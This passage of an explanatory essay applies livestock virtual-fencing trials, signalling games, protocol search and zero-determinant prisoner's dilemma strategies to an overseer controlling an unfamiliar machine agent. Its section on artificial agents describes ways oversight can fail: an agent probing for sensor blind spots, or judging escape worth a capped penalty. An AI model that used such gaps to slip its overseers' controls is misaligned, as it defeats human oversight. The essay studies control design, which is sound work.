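Both systems limit the number of pulses. After three pulses, the Nofence collar reports an escape and gives no more tones or pulses until the animal returns (Aaser, Staahltoft and colleagues, 2022, *Is Virtual Fencing an Effective Way of Enclosing Cattle?*). This protects an animal that cannot find its way back, but it also caps the punishment for leaving. An animal that wants something beyond the line badly enough can accept three pulses and then walk freely.

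### What happened in the trials

*Associative learning by cattle to enable effective and ethical virtual fences* (Lee, Henshall and colleagues, 2009) describes an early experiment in which researchers used remote controls to give tones and pulses to five heifers that approached a feed trough. The proportion that stopped, backed up or turned at the tone rose from 44 per cent in the first two sessions to 73 per cent in the next two. The small sample made this only a first indication, but later trials with automatic collars produced similar results.

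Some of these trials involved dairy cows. Fuchs and colleagues compared eight cows behind virtual fences with ten behind electric ones, and moved them to new paddocks three times. *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* followed 32 cows that moved to fresh grass daily or weekly. In *Should Dairy Cattle Be Trained to a Virtual Fence System as Individuals*, Colusso, Clark and Lomax (2020) put food 70 metres beyond the line and tested 23 cows in ten-minute sessions.

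Other researchers worked with beef cattle. Aaser and colleagues kept 12 cows on a Danish island and repeatedly changed the size of their enclosure. Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*, trained a mixed herd of 171 on a farm in Germany. The table shows the share of tones that were followed by a pulse, which should fall as the animals learn to respond to the tone.

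| Trial | Animals | Duration | Pulses as a share of tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colusso and colleagues | 23 dairy cows | Six short tests | 45% in the first four tests, 14% in the last two |
| Fuchs and colleagues | 8 dairy cows | 8 weeks | 20% in week 1, 3% in week 4, none in week 8 |
| *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* | 32 dairy cows | Training and 4 weeks | 34% in training, 2% (moved daily) or 7% (moved weekly) in week 4 |
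| Aaser and colleagues | 12 beef cows | 139 days | 10% overall |
| Pinto and colleagues | 171 beef cattle | 12 days | 50% on day 1, 17% on day 12 |

The animals learned from only a few pulses. The eight cows that Fuchs and colleagues studied each received 3 to 11 in total, and all learned to respond to the tone alone. In the German herd, 102 of the 171 animals had at least one day on which they avoided the pulse after 80 per cent or more of their tones. By then they had received about 8 to 11 pulses each, depending on their age group. The rest did not necessarily fail to learn, because many animals rarely went near the line and four never heard a tone. The fence was also off at night, which may have slowed the herd's learning.

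Pinto and colleagues found no relationship between the number of pulses an animal received in the first two days and how quickly it improved afterwards, although they had expected animals that received more pulses to improve faster. This is only weak evidence about severity, because they did not vary the strength of the pulse or randomly assign animals different numbers of pulses.

A falling share of pulses can be misleading, because an animal may simply stay away from the whole area. Researchers therefore use two measures. The success ratio is the share of tones that no pulse follows:

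success ratio = (tones − pulses) / tones.

The confidence ratio multiplies the success ratio by the number of successful responses, capped at 20, and divides by 20. An animal that hears two tones and turns back both times has a perfect success ratio of 1 but a confidence ratio of only 0.1. One that hears 30 tones and receives three pulses scores 0.9 on both, and has given much better evidence that it understands the tone.

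Moving the boundary is a more direct test of whether animals respond to the tone or to a remembered location. In *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle?*, heifers entered newly opened ground within about four hours of a change, so they were responding to the tone. The dairy cows that moved daily heard more than twice as many tones in the fourth week as those that moved weekly, 14.1 a day compared with 6.4. Yet both groups received only about one pulse per cow every five or six days, so they could explore each new boundary by listening for the tone.

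The cows in the study by Colusso and colleagues, by contrast, stopped walking towards the food at all after six tests, even though the researchers rotated three paddocks and let them eat there each morning without penalties. These cows avoided more than they needed to. Such overcaution is also a problem outside experiments. Fuchs and colleagues cite a trial by Langworthy and colleagues in which dairy cows used about 25 per cent less of their pasture each day behind a virtual fence than behind an electric one.

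What the cows learned seems to last for weeks and carry over to new fields. Fuchs and colleagues found that the cows needed to meet two new fence lines before they responded almost entirely to the tone, and they still did so in the fourth paddock. Aaser and colleagues saw more tones and pulses after they suddenly made the enclosure much smaller, which suggests that a large change can bring back some testing of the boundary.

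The trials showed little sign of lasting harm. Fuchs and colleagues found no significant difference between virtual and electric fences in milk yield, milk cortisol, food intake, body weight or lying time, although cows behind virtual fences pushed one another aside somewhat more often. With eight cows in one group and ten in the other, they could have missed moderate effects. Aaser and colleagues found that a cow was about as active in the two hours after a pulse as in the two hours before, but they had no comparison group, and a brief reaction might not show up in a two-hour total.

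### When one animal learns and the others follow

An animal can stay inside a virtual fence without learning anything from its own collar. Keshavarzi and colleagues put 64 steers with no experience of virtual fences into eight groups and followed them for three days. Across 179 encounters in which one steer reached the line first, an average of 76 per cent of the others turned back with it without receiving a tone or pulse themselves during that encounter.

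Cattle follow one another anyway, so Keshavarzi and colleagues also recorded how much of the group followed when the leading animal changed direction on an ordinary day. About 53 per cent did, compared with about 80 per cent during fence encounters of similar length. The steers apparently paid more attention to a companion that had just reacted to the collar.

This copying may also help an animal to learn the tone. All but one of the steers stopped or turned back at a tone before ever receiving a pulse, and Keshavarzi and colleagues think they had seen how others reacted. *Temporary Exclusion of Cattle from a Riparian Zone Using Virtual Fencing Technology* reports the same of ten cattle that a virtual fence kept away from a riverbank. However, grazing animals often stop without any cue, and an unfamiliar noise from the collar could also make them pause, so some of these responses may not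 have been learned from the herd.

Colusso and colleagues tested whether animals that train together depend on one another. They trained half their cows alone and half in groups of five or six, then tested each half in the other setting. Group-trained cows facing the line alone had an 88 per cent chance of going far enough to receive a tone or pulse, compared with 36 per cent for individually trained cows facing it in a group. The researchers conclude that the group-trained cows had probably relied on their companions. But the two sets of cows differed in training and also in company during the final tests, so either could have contributed to the result. Technical faults left complete collar records for only 51 of 138 tests, so the researchers relied partly on direct observation.

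A farmer who only wants the herd to stay in the field may be content with copying, which spares most animals the pulse, but copying can also produce mass failures. In two of Keshavarzi and colleagues' eight groups, all the steers broke through together at their first encounter and came back about ten minutes later. On the Danish island, three mass escapes accounted for 104 of the trial's 197 pulses. An overseer with several machines should therefore test each one alone before concluding that they have all learned.

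### How the penalty fails

The overseer should first check whether the agent can predict and prevent the penalty. Lee, Colditz and Campbell (2018) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Impact of New Animal Management Technologies* that animals become stressed when they cannot predict or control what happens to them. An animal can do neither at its first encounter, and a faulty collar that gives pulses without tones, or gives them in the middle of the field, would leave it unable to do either. The overseer would see the animal still receiving as many pulses per tone as at the start, or running in no consistent direction.

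Kearton, Marini and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Predictability and Controllability on Stress Responses*, studied penalties that an animal can predict but not avoid. Some of their 80 sheep heard a tone before a pulse and learned that they could prevent the pulse by stopping or turning. Others received a pulse after every tone, whatever they did. In the final test, the first group heard the tone and reacted no more strongly than untrained sheep that heard nothing. Sheep that received the unavoidable pulse had higher cortisol and body temperature than the untrained sheep and spent more time running.

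The experiment supports making penalties avoidable, but it does not separate the effect of control from the effect of the pulse itself. In the final test, the sheep that had learned to avoid the pulse heard only a tone, while the most stressed group received a pulse. That group's cortisol and temperature also did not differ significantly from those of the other trained sheep.

A poorly placed boundary can make a penalty unavoidable even when the collar works. Aaser and colleagues put one just beyond a ditch. The cows received pulses halfway across, where they could not turn round, so all twelve kept going and escaped. Later, the researchers closed a gravel road but left the land on both sides open, and the cows set off a disproportionate number of warnings there. Such mistakes show up on a map as clusters of tones and pulses.

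*Foundations of Virtual Fencing* (Mayer, Antaya and colleagues, 2024) recommends corners wider than 90 degrees, because an animal in a sharp corner may turn away from one boundary and meet another. If this keeps happening, the animal may develop learned helplessness, in which it no longer connects the electric pulses with its own behaviour and endures them without trying to escape. An overseer could mistake this for stubbornness and increase the penalty, which would make things worse.

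The system can work badly for some animals even when the average result is good. In the German herd, differences between individuals accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the daily success ratio, and one animal heard 101 tones in twelve days, while the average was about 22. On the Danish island, the cows that set off the most warnings in the first two weeks also tended to set off the most in the following months, so an overseer can identify difficult individuals early. Even so, the fence can still contain such animals. *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland* reports that cows that engaged with the fence often and cows that engaged with it less both stayed inside more than 99 per cent of the time.

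Some animals understand the penalty and accept it. Verdon, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-Exposure to an Electrical Stimulus Primes Associative Pairing*, trained 26 dairy heifers one at a time, with grain beyond the line. From the fourth session, 81 per cent of the heifers either consistently avoided the forbidden area or consistently put up with the pulses to reach the food. In one of the two sets of heifers, pulses appeared to become less frequent after the researchers provided fresh silage, so hunger may partly explain why some heifers put up with them. Similarly, when someone accidentally placed food near the German herd's line, more animals approached it, and the average success ratio fell to 0.56 that day.

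In the deterrence condition, the food increased g while p and s stayed the same. A heifer that walks through the pulses to get grain may have learned the rule as well as one that turns back. The overseer can tell a strong motive from a failure to learn by removing the attraction. If the agent then stops at the line, more training will not solve the problem, and the overseer has to reduce the gain, raise the penalty or block the way.

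Finally, the agent may stop responding to a tone that has no consequences. Mayer and colleagues warn that this can happen if someone switches the pulses off for a long time. James, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically informed algorithms for modeling cattle response to auditory cues*, represent the strength of an animal's response after t such tones as

H(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate at which it loses interest. If λ were 0.1, the response would fall to 37 per cent of its original strength after ten tones. Sounds on their own, even unpleasant ones, appear ineffective at containing cattle, according to the review *Some attributes of pasture-based systems as they relate to dairy cow welfare*.

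In the eighth week, the cows studied by Fuchs and colleagues received tones but no pulses. They still turned back, so they never found out whether a pulse would have followed. A penalty can therefore keep working when the overseer rarely has to use it, as long as it still applies to the occasional animal that goes on. An early sign of trouble would be animals going further past the line before they turn.

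### From cattle to artificial agents

The arithmetic of detection applies to any agent that learns from experience, but an overseer of artificial agents can sometimes detect violations more reliably than a farmer can. Software can record every action that passes through it, which brings the probability of detection, p, close to 1 without satellite errors. It is then better to start with a modest penalty immediately after every violation than with a large one after an occasional inspection.

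The carrier's penalty could work like the collar. A tone sounds near the edge of the strip. If the carrier goes on, it loses 1 unit of charge per second until it turns round. If a full crossing takes ten seconds, the carrier loses 10 units to gain 4, but it loses only 2 if it turns back after two seconds. The carrier can learn something from these losses even if the tone means nothing to it, and how a machine could come to understand the tone is a separate problem.

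The choice of penalty is harder to carry over from livestock to machines. Farmers knew from long experience with electric fences that cattle dislike shocks. In *The Effect of Virtual Fencing Stimuli on Stress Responses and Behavior*, untrained sheep found the pulse less unpleasant than being held still, and the tone almost harmless. An overseer of a machine lacks this knowledge and must first find something the machine acts to keep, as described in the discussion of payments. The penalty must also leave the machine able to obey. Cutting all power on the strip would strand the carrier in the place it is supposed to leave, much as the ditch trapped the cows.

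A cow may also shy away from a sudden pulse before she has learned anything, often in the right direction. But even the heifers that Verdon and colleagues trained showed no visible response to about half of the pulses in the first three sessions. A machine may have no tendency to retreat. It could stop, speed up or continue as before, and if it never turns back, it cannot learn that turning back ends the loss. The overseer could arrange early encounters in which retreat is the easiest option. Mayer and colleagues similarly recommend placing the first virtual lines for cattle along physical fences.

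Experience with earlier penalties may help or hinder an agent's learning. Heifers that knew electric fences learned the collar faster in a study by Verdon and colleagues, who had expected the opposite because earlier shocks had slowed such learning in laboratory rodents. Among these heifers, those that had deliberately investigated the electric fence most often received the smallest share of pulses. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a machine with a history of other penalties will respond to a new penalty as a machine without that history would.

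A cow also remembers what she has learned when she moves to another field, whereas a language model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone stores a record or trains it again. Without that, it may have to learn the same lesson from the same penalty each session. But an operator can copy a trained system, and every copy starts with what the original learned, including any mistake about what the penalty was for. The overseer has to test separately whether AI agents apply a penalty's lesson to new situations.

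Cattle are also unlikely to study how the collar works. A capable artificial agent might look for places where the sensor fails, or calculate that free movement afterwards is worth three penalties. The limit on pulses is a reasonable protection for cows, but it needs a backup when the agent can plan. Pinto and colleagues trained their herd with an electrified wire beyond the virtual line, to stop any animal that crossed the line. The overseer can do the same by keeping a fence on the far side of the trial strip.

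## Building a warning signal without a shared language

An agent that understands a warning can turn back before it loses anything, and a tone or a lamp takes the overseer almost no effort to use. At first, though, the tone at the edge of the strip means nothing to the carrier. An overseer can give it a meaning without a shared language, but how hard this is depends on how much the two already have in common.

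### How an arbitrary signal acquires a meaning

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game between a sender, who sees the state of the world, and a receiver, who does not. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver responds with an act, and both win if the act suits the state. Skyrms (2008) explains in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that the signals have no meaning of their own, so the players have to arrive at one.

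Suppose the cable under the strip carries current only some of the time. The overseer wants the carrier to go round when the cable is live and to cross when it is dead, so that loads arrive sooner. Crossing saves the carrier 4 units of charge, but the overseer takes away 10 units if the cable is live, leaving the carrier 6 units worse off. Both sides now want the same act in each state, though for different reasons. The overseer knows whether the cable is live and controls a lamp that shows blue or amber.

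| Outcome | Cable live | Cable dead |
|---|---|---|
| A signalling system | Blue, carrier goes round | Amber, carrier crosses |
| The opposite signalling system | Amber, carrier goes round | Blue, carrier crosses |
| Pooling | Blue, carrier crosses | Blue, carrier crosses |

Both signalling systems work perfectly, and neither colour is better suited to mean danger. Pooling, where the lamp never changes and the carrier ignores it, is also stable if the cable is usually dead. The carrier would learn nothing by watching the lamp, and changing the lamp would not affect what the carrier does.

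*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses urns to describe how players can learn a signaling system by reinforcement. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player chooses by drawing a ball and, after a success, adds another of the same kind.

At the start they succeed half the time. Suppose the cable is live, the lamp happens to show blue and the carrier happens to go round. The "live" urn now holds two blue balls and one amber, and the carrier's "blue" urn holds two balls for going round and one for crossing. The next time the cable is live, the chance of success is

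2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18,

or about 61 per cent. When the cable is dead, blue now succeeds only a third of the time, while amber still succeeds half the time. The players will therefore tend to settle on amber for a dead cable, so one lucky guess can start to give both colours a meaning. The carrier needs no concept of a cable for this. It only has to tell the colours apart and repeat what has paid off.

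Skyrms reports that with two equally likely states, almost every starting population evolves a signalling system. If one state is much more likely than the other, some populations get stuck in pooling. With three states, some settle on a single signal for two of them, even when all three are equally likely.

The overseer can avoid part of this problem by deciding from the start that blue means live and never changing it, so that only the carrier has to learn. The carrier may still ignore the lamp if looking at it reduces its gain, a possibility that Skyrms also considers. Let q be the share of trips on which the cable is live. A carrier that always crosses gains 4 − 10q units per trip on average, and one that follows the lamp gains 4(1 − q), before subtracting anything it loses by slowing down to look. If q is 0.05, these come to 3.5 and 3.8, so the carrier does better to ignore the lamp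 if slowing down loses it more than 0.3 units. If q is 0.4, they come to 0 and 2.4, so it does better to look unless slowing down loses it more than 2.4 units.

### When interests conflict

Lewis's players want the same outcome, but on the strip the carrier and the overseer do so only because of the penalty. Without the penalty, the carrier would gain 4 units by crossing whatever the lamp showed, so it would have no reason to respond to the lamp.

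When the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict, signals become vaguer but not necessarily useless. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites Crawford and Sobel's result that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example with three states. In each of the first two, the receiver earns 10 from the act that matches the state, but the sender earns only 2. A compromise act earns the receiver 8 and the sender 10. If the sender used a different signal for each of these two states, the receiver would always choose the matching act, so the sender uses one signal for both. The receiver can then expect only 5 from guessing, and chooses the compromise. In the third state, both prefer the same act, and the sender uses a separate signal for that state.

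An overseer with an unreliable sensor has a similar reason to be vague. The carrier would benefit from knowing when the sensor is broken, so the overseer hides this by showing blue whenever the cable is live, whether or not the sensor works. Going round on blue is still better for the carrier if the sensor works on more than 40 per cent of those trips, since the break-even point is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

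*Communication and Common Interest* finds that signals can carry information even when sender and receiver rank the receiver's acts in opposite orders in every state. It does not claim this for constant-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people with conflicting interests also developed partly informative signals, but these people shared a language and a world model outside the game.

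### Trying protocols until one works

In a signalling game, both players know which signals are available, but an overseer of an unfamiliar agent may not know whether the agent responds to sound, light or radio, or to what pattern. Engineering theories often assume this problem does not arise. For example, *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (Shao, Cao and Gündüz, 2022) considers parties that already share a language or can negotiate one first.

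In *Universal Semantic Communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2007) ask whether two intelligent beings can communicate with no common language or background, and they start from what each party hopes to gain. In an early draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), a human, Bob, has a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him but that an alien, Alice, could answer. Bob does not know how to ask her or how to interpret her reply.

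Bob works through a list of every possible protocol, meaning every program for turning his questions into messages and her messages into answers. He checks each result with an interactive proof, a series of partly random follow-up questions that a false answer will almost certainly fail. If an answer fails, Bob tries the next protocol. This works for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, a class known as PSPACE. It does not work for harder problems, because Bob cannot check the answers.

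*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extends the method to other goals. A "user" wants something done and a "server" can help. For example, a computer can find out which format a printer accepts by trying each one and checking what comes out. The paper calls a goal control-oriented if success depends only on what the server does. Keeping the carrier off the strip is such a goal, with the overseer as user and the carrier as server.

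The user needs a way to check its progress, which Goldreich and colleagues call sensing. The check must be safe, meaning that it eventually reports failure whenever the user is failing. If the strip's sensor misses crossings, the overseer may keep a signal that does nothing. The check must also be viable, meaning that it keeps reporting success when a suitable protocol is working. The overseer may discard a signal that works if birds set off the sensor.

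The server must also be helpful, meaning that some protocol would achieve the goal with it no matter what the user and server have already exchanged. Even a carrier that cares only about its battery is helpful in this sense if some combination of tones and penalties would keep it off the strip. A carrier that stops responding for good after one confusing signal is not helpful, because one failed attempt would ruin all later ones. If both conditions hold, the user can succeed with any server in the class without knowing in advance which one it faces.

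Success doesn't show that the two sides understand each other. Juba and Sudan imagine that Alice has swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", and of every other such pair. She and Bob could still talk sensibly without ever noticing. Similarly, if a carrier goes round when the signal is blue, its overseer cannot tell whether blue means "danger", "loss" or just "turn" to the carrier. Such a signal is enough for conformity, but it does little to answer LaCroix's claim that aligning complex values requires language.

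### What the search costs

There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so each extra bit in a protocol's description doubles the number of protocols the user may have to try. Goldreich and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this exponential growth. Their example is a server that ignores every message that does not begin with the correct password. The server responds to every wrong guess with silence, so the user learns only that the guess was wrong.

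If the overseer tries one protocol a minute, going through every 10-bit password takes about 17 hours. For 20 bits it takes two years, and for 30 bits about 2,000 years. Goldreich and colleagues prove that for at least one ℓ-bit password, 2^((ℓ−3)/2) errors are unavoidable. That is fewer than the number of possible passwords, but it also grows exponentially with ℓ.

The number of attempts depends on how far down the list the right protocol is, so the overseer should start with the likeliest ones. If a tone at the edge is first on the list and the carrier responds to it, the search ends almost immediately. Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that for some natural classes of servers, the number of attempts could grow only with the logarithm of the protocol's position. Finding the 1,024th protocol would then take about ten attempts instead of a thousand.

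Most of Goldreich and colleagues' results count a user as successful if it fails only a limited number of times. On the strip, each failure may be a crossing, so the overseer cannot search this way where one crossing would be a disaster. It can search on the trial strip instead, much as they suggest testing a protocol on small, harmless cases. They also show that being able to reset the server helps, because earlier mistakes no longer affect later attempts. Restarting the carrier may have the same effect if the carrier keeps no memory of what happened before.

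### An agent that no protocol would move

When Alice is unhelpful, the theory guarantees only that Bob's checks make him unlikely to accept a false answer from her. An overseer in his position would know that every protocol so far had failed, but not whether the next would fail too, because an agent that no signal can influence looks the same as one that is waiting for a longer password.

In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2009) state the general requirement that goals be "verifiable and compatible". Goldreich and colleagues also consider two parties, each with its own goal. Both can succeed if each uses a strategy that adapts to the other and helps it, but the theory does not ensure that they will help. A carrier that wants to cross a live strip and an overseer that wants to prevent it have incompatible goals. The overseer can make these goals compatible by adding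 a payment or a penalty, but not by introducing a new signal alone.

### Limits that need no announcement

An overseer can shorten the search by choosing a limit that the agent is likely to guess. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such guesses in *The Strategy of Conflict* as part of what he called tacit bargaining, in which the parties cannot or will not talk. They might be enemies trying to keep a war limited, or neighbours who are not on speaking terms.

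Schelling (1980) gave puzzles to an informal sample of people. In one, each person ticked one of sixteen squares, and everyone won if they all ticked the same one. Of 41 people, 24 chose the top left corner. Two of them picked at random would therefore agree at least a third of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if they had guessed blindly. In another puzzle, people had to meet someone in New York without arranging a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

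This often works even when the obvious choice suits one side better. If two parachutists dislike walking and their map shows a single house, the one who lands further away may still walk to it, because neither can propose anywhere else. The place has to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

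Conduct alone can convey a limit of this kind. An army that retreats to a river and makes its stand there shows its enemy where it intends to stop more clearly than one that halts in the middle of a plain. An overseer that starts penalising the carrier at a ditch gives it a similar clue. If the limit could be anywhere along 100 metres, even a carrier that searches efficiently may need seven trials to locate it to the nearest metre. If it considers only four conspicuous lines, two trials are enough. A simple rule such as "never cross" is also easier to convey than one that allows three crossings a day with light loads.

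Schelling stresses that what seems prominent depends on who is looking. Most people trying to find a partner in a circular area might go to its centre, but in an irregular area only a mathematician would expect to meet the partner at the centre of gravity. A carrier that steers by map coordinates may find a round-number grid line more noticeable than a ditch. Without a shared world model, a limit that seems obvious to the overseer may seem arbitrary to the agent, which then has to find it by trial and error. The overseer can reduce this risk by watching where the carrier slows down or turns when there are no penalties, and placing the limit there.

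Schelling's players also know that the other side is trying to coordinate with them, which an unfamiliar agent may not know. The warning can work without this knowledge, because the carrier only has to notice that losses begin at the ditch. But the overseer cannot expect the carrier to treat the ditch as a boundary before the first loss.

### Hints, messages and sanctions in the Nest experiments

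Once agents understand warnings, these can replace some penalties. Tzeng and colleagues tested this with their Nest framework in the simulated pandemic described earlier, where the sanction was forced quarantine. The 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, could stay at home or go to a park, a café or a clinic. They learned by trial and error over 100,000 steps, and the results are averages of 20 runs.

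The experiment compared five societies, one of which had no enforcement. In the other four, the chance of some reaction was 38 per cent, so that agents received a similar amount of information. One of the four used only sanctions, while each of the other three used sanctions 20 per cent of the time and a softer reaction 18 per cent.

| Reactions | Infected agents staying home | Healthy at the end | Vaccinated |
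|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 46% | 82% |
| Sanctions only | 96% | 78% | 37% |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 95% | 67% | 33% |
| Sanctions and direct messages | 95% | 76% | 35% |
| Sanctions and hints | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Direct messages replaced nearly half of the sanctions with almost no loss of compliance. This is the most useful result for an overseer because it suggests that a warning the agent understands can produce much of the compliance that a penalty would.

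The advantage of hints is harder to interpret. Agents in the society with hints also received internal rewards for keeping the norm and penalties for breaking it, representing pleasure and guilt, while agents that received direct messages did not. Guilt alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the society with expressed emotions also had it and did no better than sanctions alone. But nobody tested direct messages together with guilt. The large difference in health may also be due in large part to vaccination, which the enforced rule did not require. Compliance with the rule itself was only three or four percentage points higher with hints.

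All of this assumes much shared understanding, since no agent had to discover what a warning meant. The carrier would have to learn what the tone means from the penalties that follow it.

### Choosing a signal

The overseer should choose a cue that the agent can detect and that nothing else on the site produces. A beep is a poor warning if trucks on the site beep when they reverse. The overseer can try several sounds and lights without penalties and watch for any change in the agent's speed or direction. A change shows that the agent has detected the cue, but the agent may also detect a cue and have no reason to react.

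Starting with two signals and keeping their meanings fixed works best, since a third makes it easier for the carrier to confuse two of them. The overseer should penalize the carrier every time it ignores a warning, and never without warning it first. The warning must also leave the carrier time to obey. A carrier that travels at 2 metres a second and takes 3 seconds to stop needs the warning at least 6 metres before the penalty begins.

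The overseer should also plan for equipment failure. If a tone means danger and the loudspeaker breaks, the carrier will treat the silence as a sign that crossing is safe. A lamp can avoid this if only amber permits crossing, but the overseer then has to penalise some crossings under a dark lamp during training, so that the carrier learns to treat a dark lamp like a blue one.

The penalty should apply on many early training trips, perhaps close to half, because a carrier that rarely encounters it gains little by watching the lamp. The overseer can arrange this on the trial strip, whether or not the real cable is live.

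Finally, the overseer should set a limit on the search before starting. It might try the twenty signals most likely to work, each for a fixed number of trips. If none works, it can go back to penalties without a warning, or to a fence.

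## Enforcing a rule through repeated interaction

An overseer that cannot pay, fine or block an agent may still interact with it repeatedly. If the overseer's conduct matters to the agent, the overseer can choose how to act based on what the agent did last time. Tacit bargaining also relies on conduct alone, but each side tries to guess what the other expects. The strategies below can affect even an agent that doesn't know the overseer exists.

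Suppose the overseer drives a truck through a junction that the carrier also uses. The overseer controls neither the carrier's power nor the ground around the strip. On each trip the overseer either gives way or goes first, and the carrier either goes round the strip or crosses it. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The overseer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Carrier goes round | Carrier crosses |
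|---|---|---|
| Overseer gives way | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Overseer goes first | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier two-player example. Giving way and going round count as cooperating, and the other two moves count as defecting. Defecting gives a higher payoff on any single trip, but repetition changes this because each side can respond to the other's earlier moves.

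### Fixing the other side's payoff

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player who remembers only the previous round can control the long-run payoffs to a surprising degree. The player's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. In the table, "change" is the overseer's probability of giving way on the next trip minus its last move, where giving way counts as 1 and going first as 0.

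| Last trip | Carrier's payoff | Chance of giving way next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer gave way, carrier went round | 3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Overseer gave way, carrier crossed | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Overseer went first, carrier went round | 0 | 2/3 | +2/3 |
| Overseer went first, carrier crossed | 1 | 1/3 | +1/3 |

In every row the change equals (2 − carrier's payoff)/3. The overseer's move is always 0 or 1, so the expected changes over any number of trips cannot add up to more than 1 or less than −1. The average change therefore shrinks towards zero, and the carrier's average payoff approaches 2. Over 100 trips its expected total is within 3 points of 200. This holds however the carrier chooses, so a longer memory or a cleverer plan will not help it.

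Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants. Let s_O and s_C be the average payoffs of the overseer and the carrier. If the four changes equal the same weighted sum of the two players' payoffs plus a constant, α × overseer's payoff + β × carrier's payoff + γ, then

α s_O + β s_C + γ = 0.

They call these zero-determinant strategies, because the choice makes a certain determinant equal zero. Press found the first ones by accident, as he recalls in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. His search program kept crashing because it relied on each player's strategy affecting that player's own score, which is not always the case.

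With the payoffs above, the overseer can fix the carrier's average payoff anywhere from 1 to 3. But a fixed average gives the carrier no reason to obey. If the overseer sets it at 2, the carrier averages 2 whether it crosses on every trip or on none, while the overseer averages 0.75 in the first case and 3.67 in the second.

The overseer could get round this by changing the level at which it fixes the carrier's average payoff. The probabilities 7/8, 3/8, 5/8, 3/8 fix it at 2.5, and 5/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8 fix it at 1.5. The overseer could review the carrier's record every 200 trips and choose the higher level only if there were few crossings. Press and Dyson suggest a similar scheme, in which a player's score depends on an arbitrary property of that player's last 1,000 moves. In principle this could enforce almost any rule about the carrier's moves. However, the carrier would have to link its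 payoffs in one period to its conduct in the previous one, and an agent that learns only from the last few trips would miss the link.

### Tying the two payoffs together

The strategy 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0 gives the carrier a more immediate reason to go round. Here each change equals [(overseer's payoff − 1) − 3 × (carrier's payoff − 1)]/26, so in the long run

s_O − 1 = 3(s_C − 1).

When the carrier's average payoff rises above 1, the overseer's rises three times as far above 1. If the carrier always crosses, both end up with 1. If it always goes round, the overseer gives way on 7 trips in 11 and averages 3.73, while the carrier averages 1.91, the most it can get. Press and Dyson call the strategy extortionate because of this unequal split.

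This works only on an agent that adapts. A carrier with a fixed program will keep crossing for 1 point a trip. Press and Dyson simulated a harsher strategy, with a ratio of 5, against opponents that improved their own payoff in small steps. In every run the opponent came to cooperate, which gave it 1.59 points and the extortioner 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, and their formulas show that it depends on the payoffs. If mutual defection were worth 2.6 points each, a carrier that always crossed would lose slightly when it first began to go round, so one that learned in small steps would never switch.

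An agent that understands more may be harder to control. If the carrier realises that the overseer could change its strategy, it may keep crossing in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. If the overseer never changes its strategy, continuing to cross only harms the carrier, but an overseer that shares no language with the carrier cannot tell it this.

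### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 students. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, earning 50, 30, 10 or 0 euro cents a round. Nobody told the students how long the game would last or what they were playing against. Some faced an extortionate program, whose stronger version used the ratio of 3 from the example above. Others faced a generous program, which let them earn at least as much as it did. Against either kind, students earned the most by cooperating fully.

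The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts. But people cooperated with them in only 34.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 67.7 per cent with the generous programs. The strongly extortionate program earned 19.2 cents a round, about half of what it would have earned from a fully cooperative opponent. The two generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents.

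In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generosity. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cooperating 10 per cent less often against strong extortion reduced a person's own earnings by 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. So although the experimenters set the cash payoffs, those payoffs did not include the value that many players placed on equality.

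Sixty rounds may also be too few to learn what a partly random program rewards. Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 students in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), varying the length of the game and whether the students knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortion did better than generosity only when the game lasted 500 rounds and the students knew they were playing a computer. It then averaged 2.94 points a round, against 2.26 for generosity, and the students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. When students played 500 rounds without knowing their opponent was a computer, generosity still did better.

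People apparently resist extortion less when there is no person on the other side who could treat them unfairly or give in. An agent of unknown design might not care about fairness and might accept extortion sooner than people do, or it might object to something the overseer has not considered.

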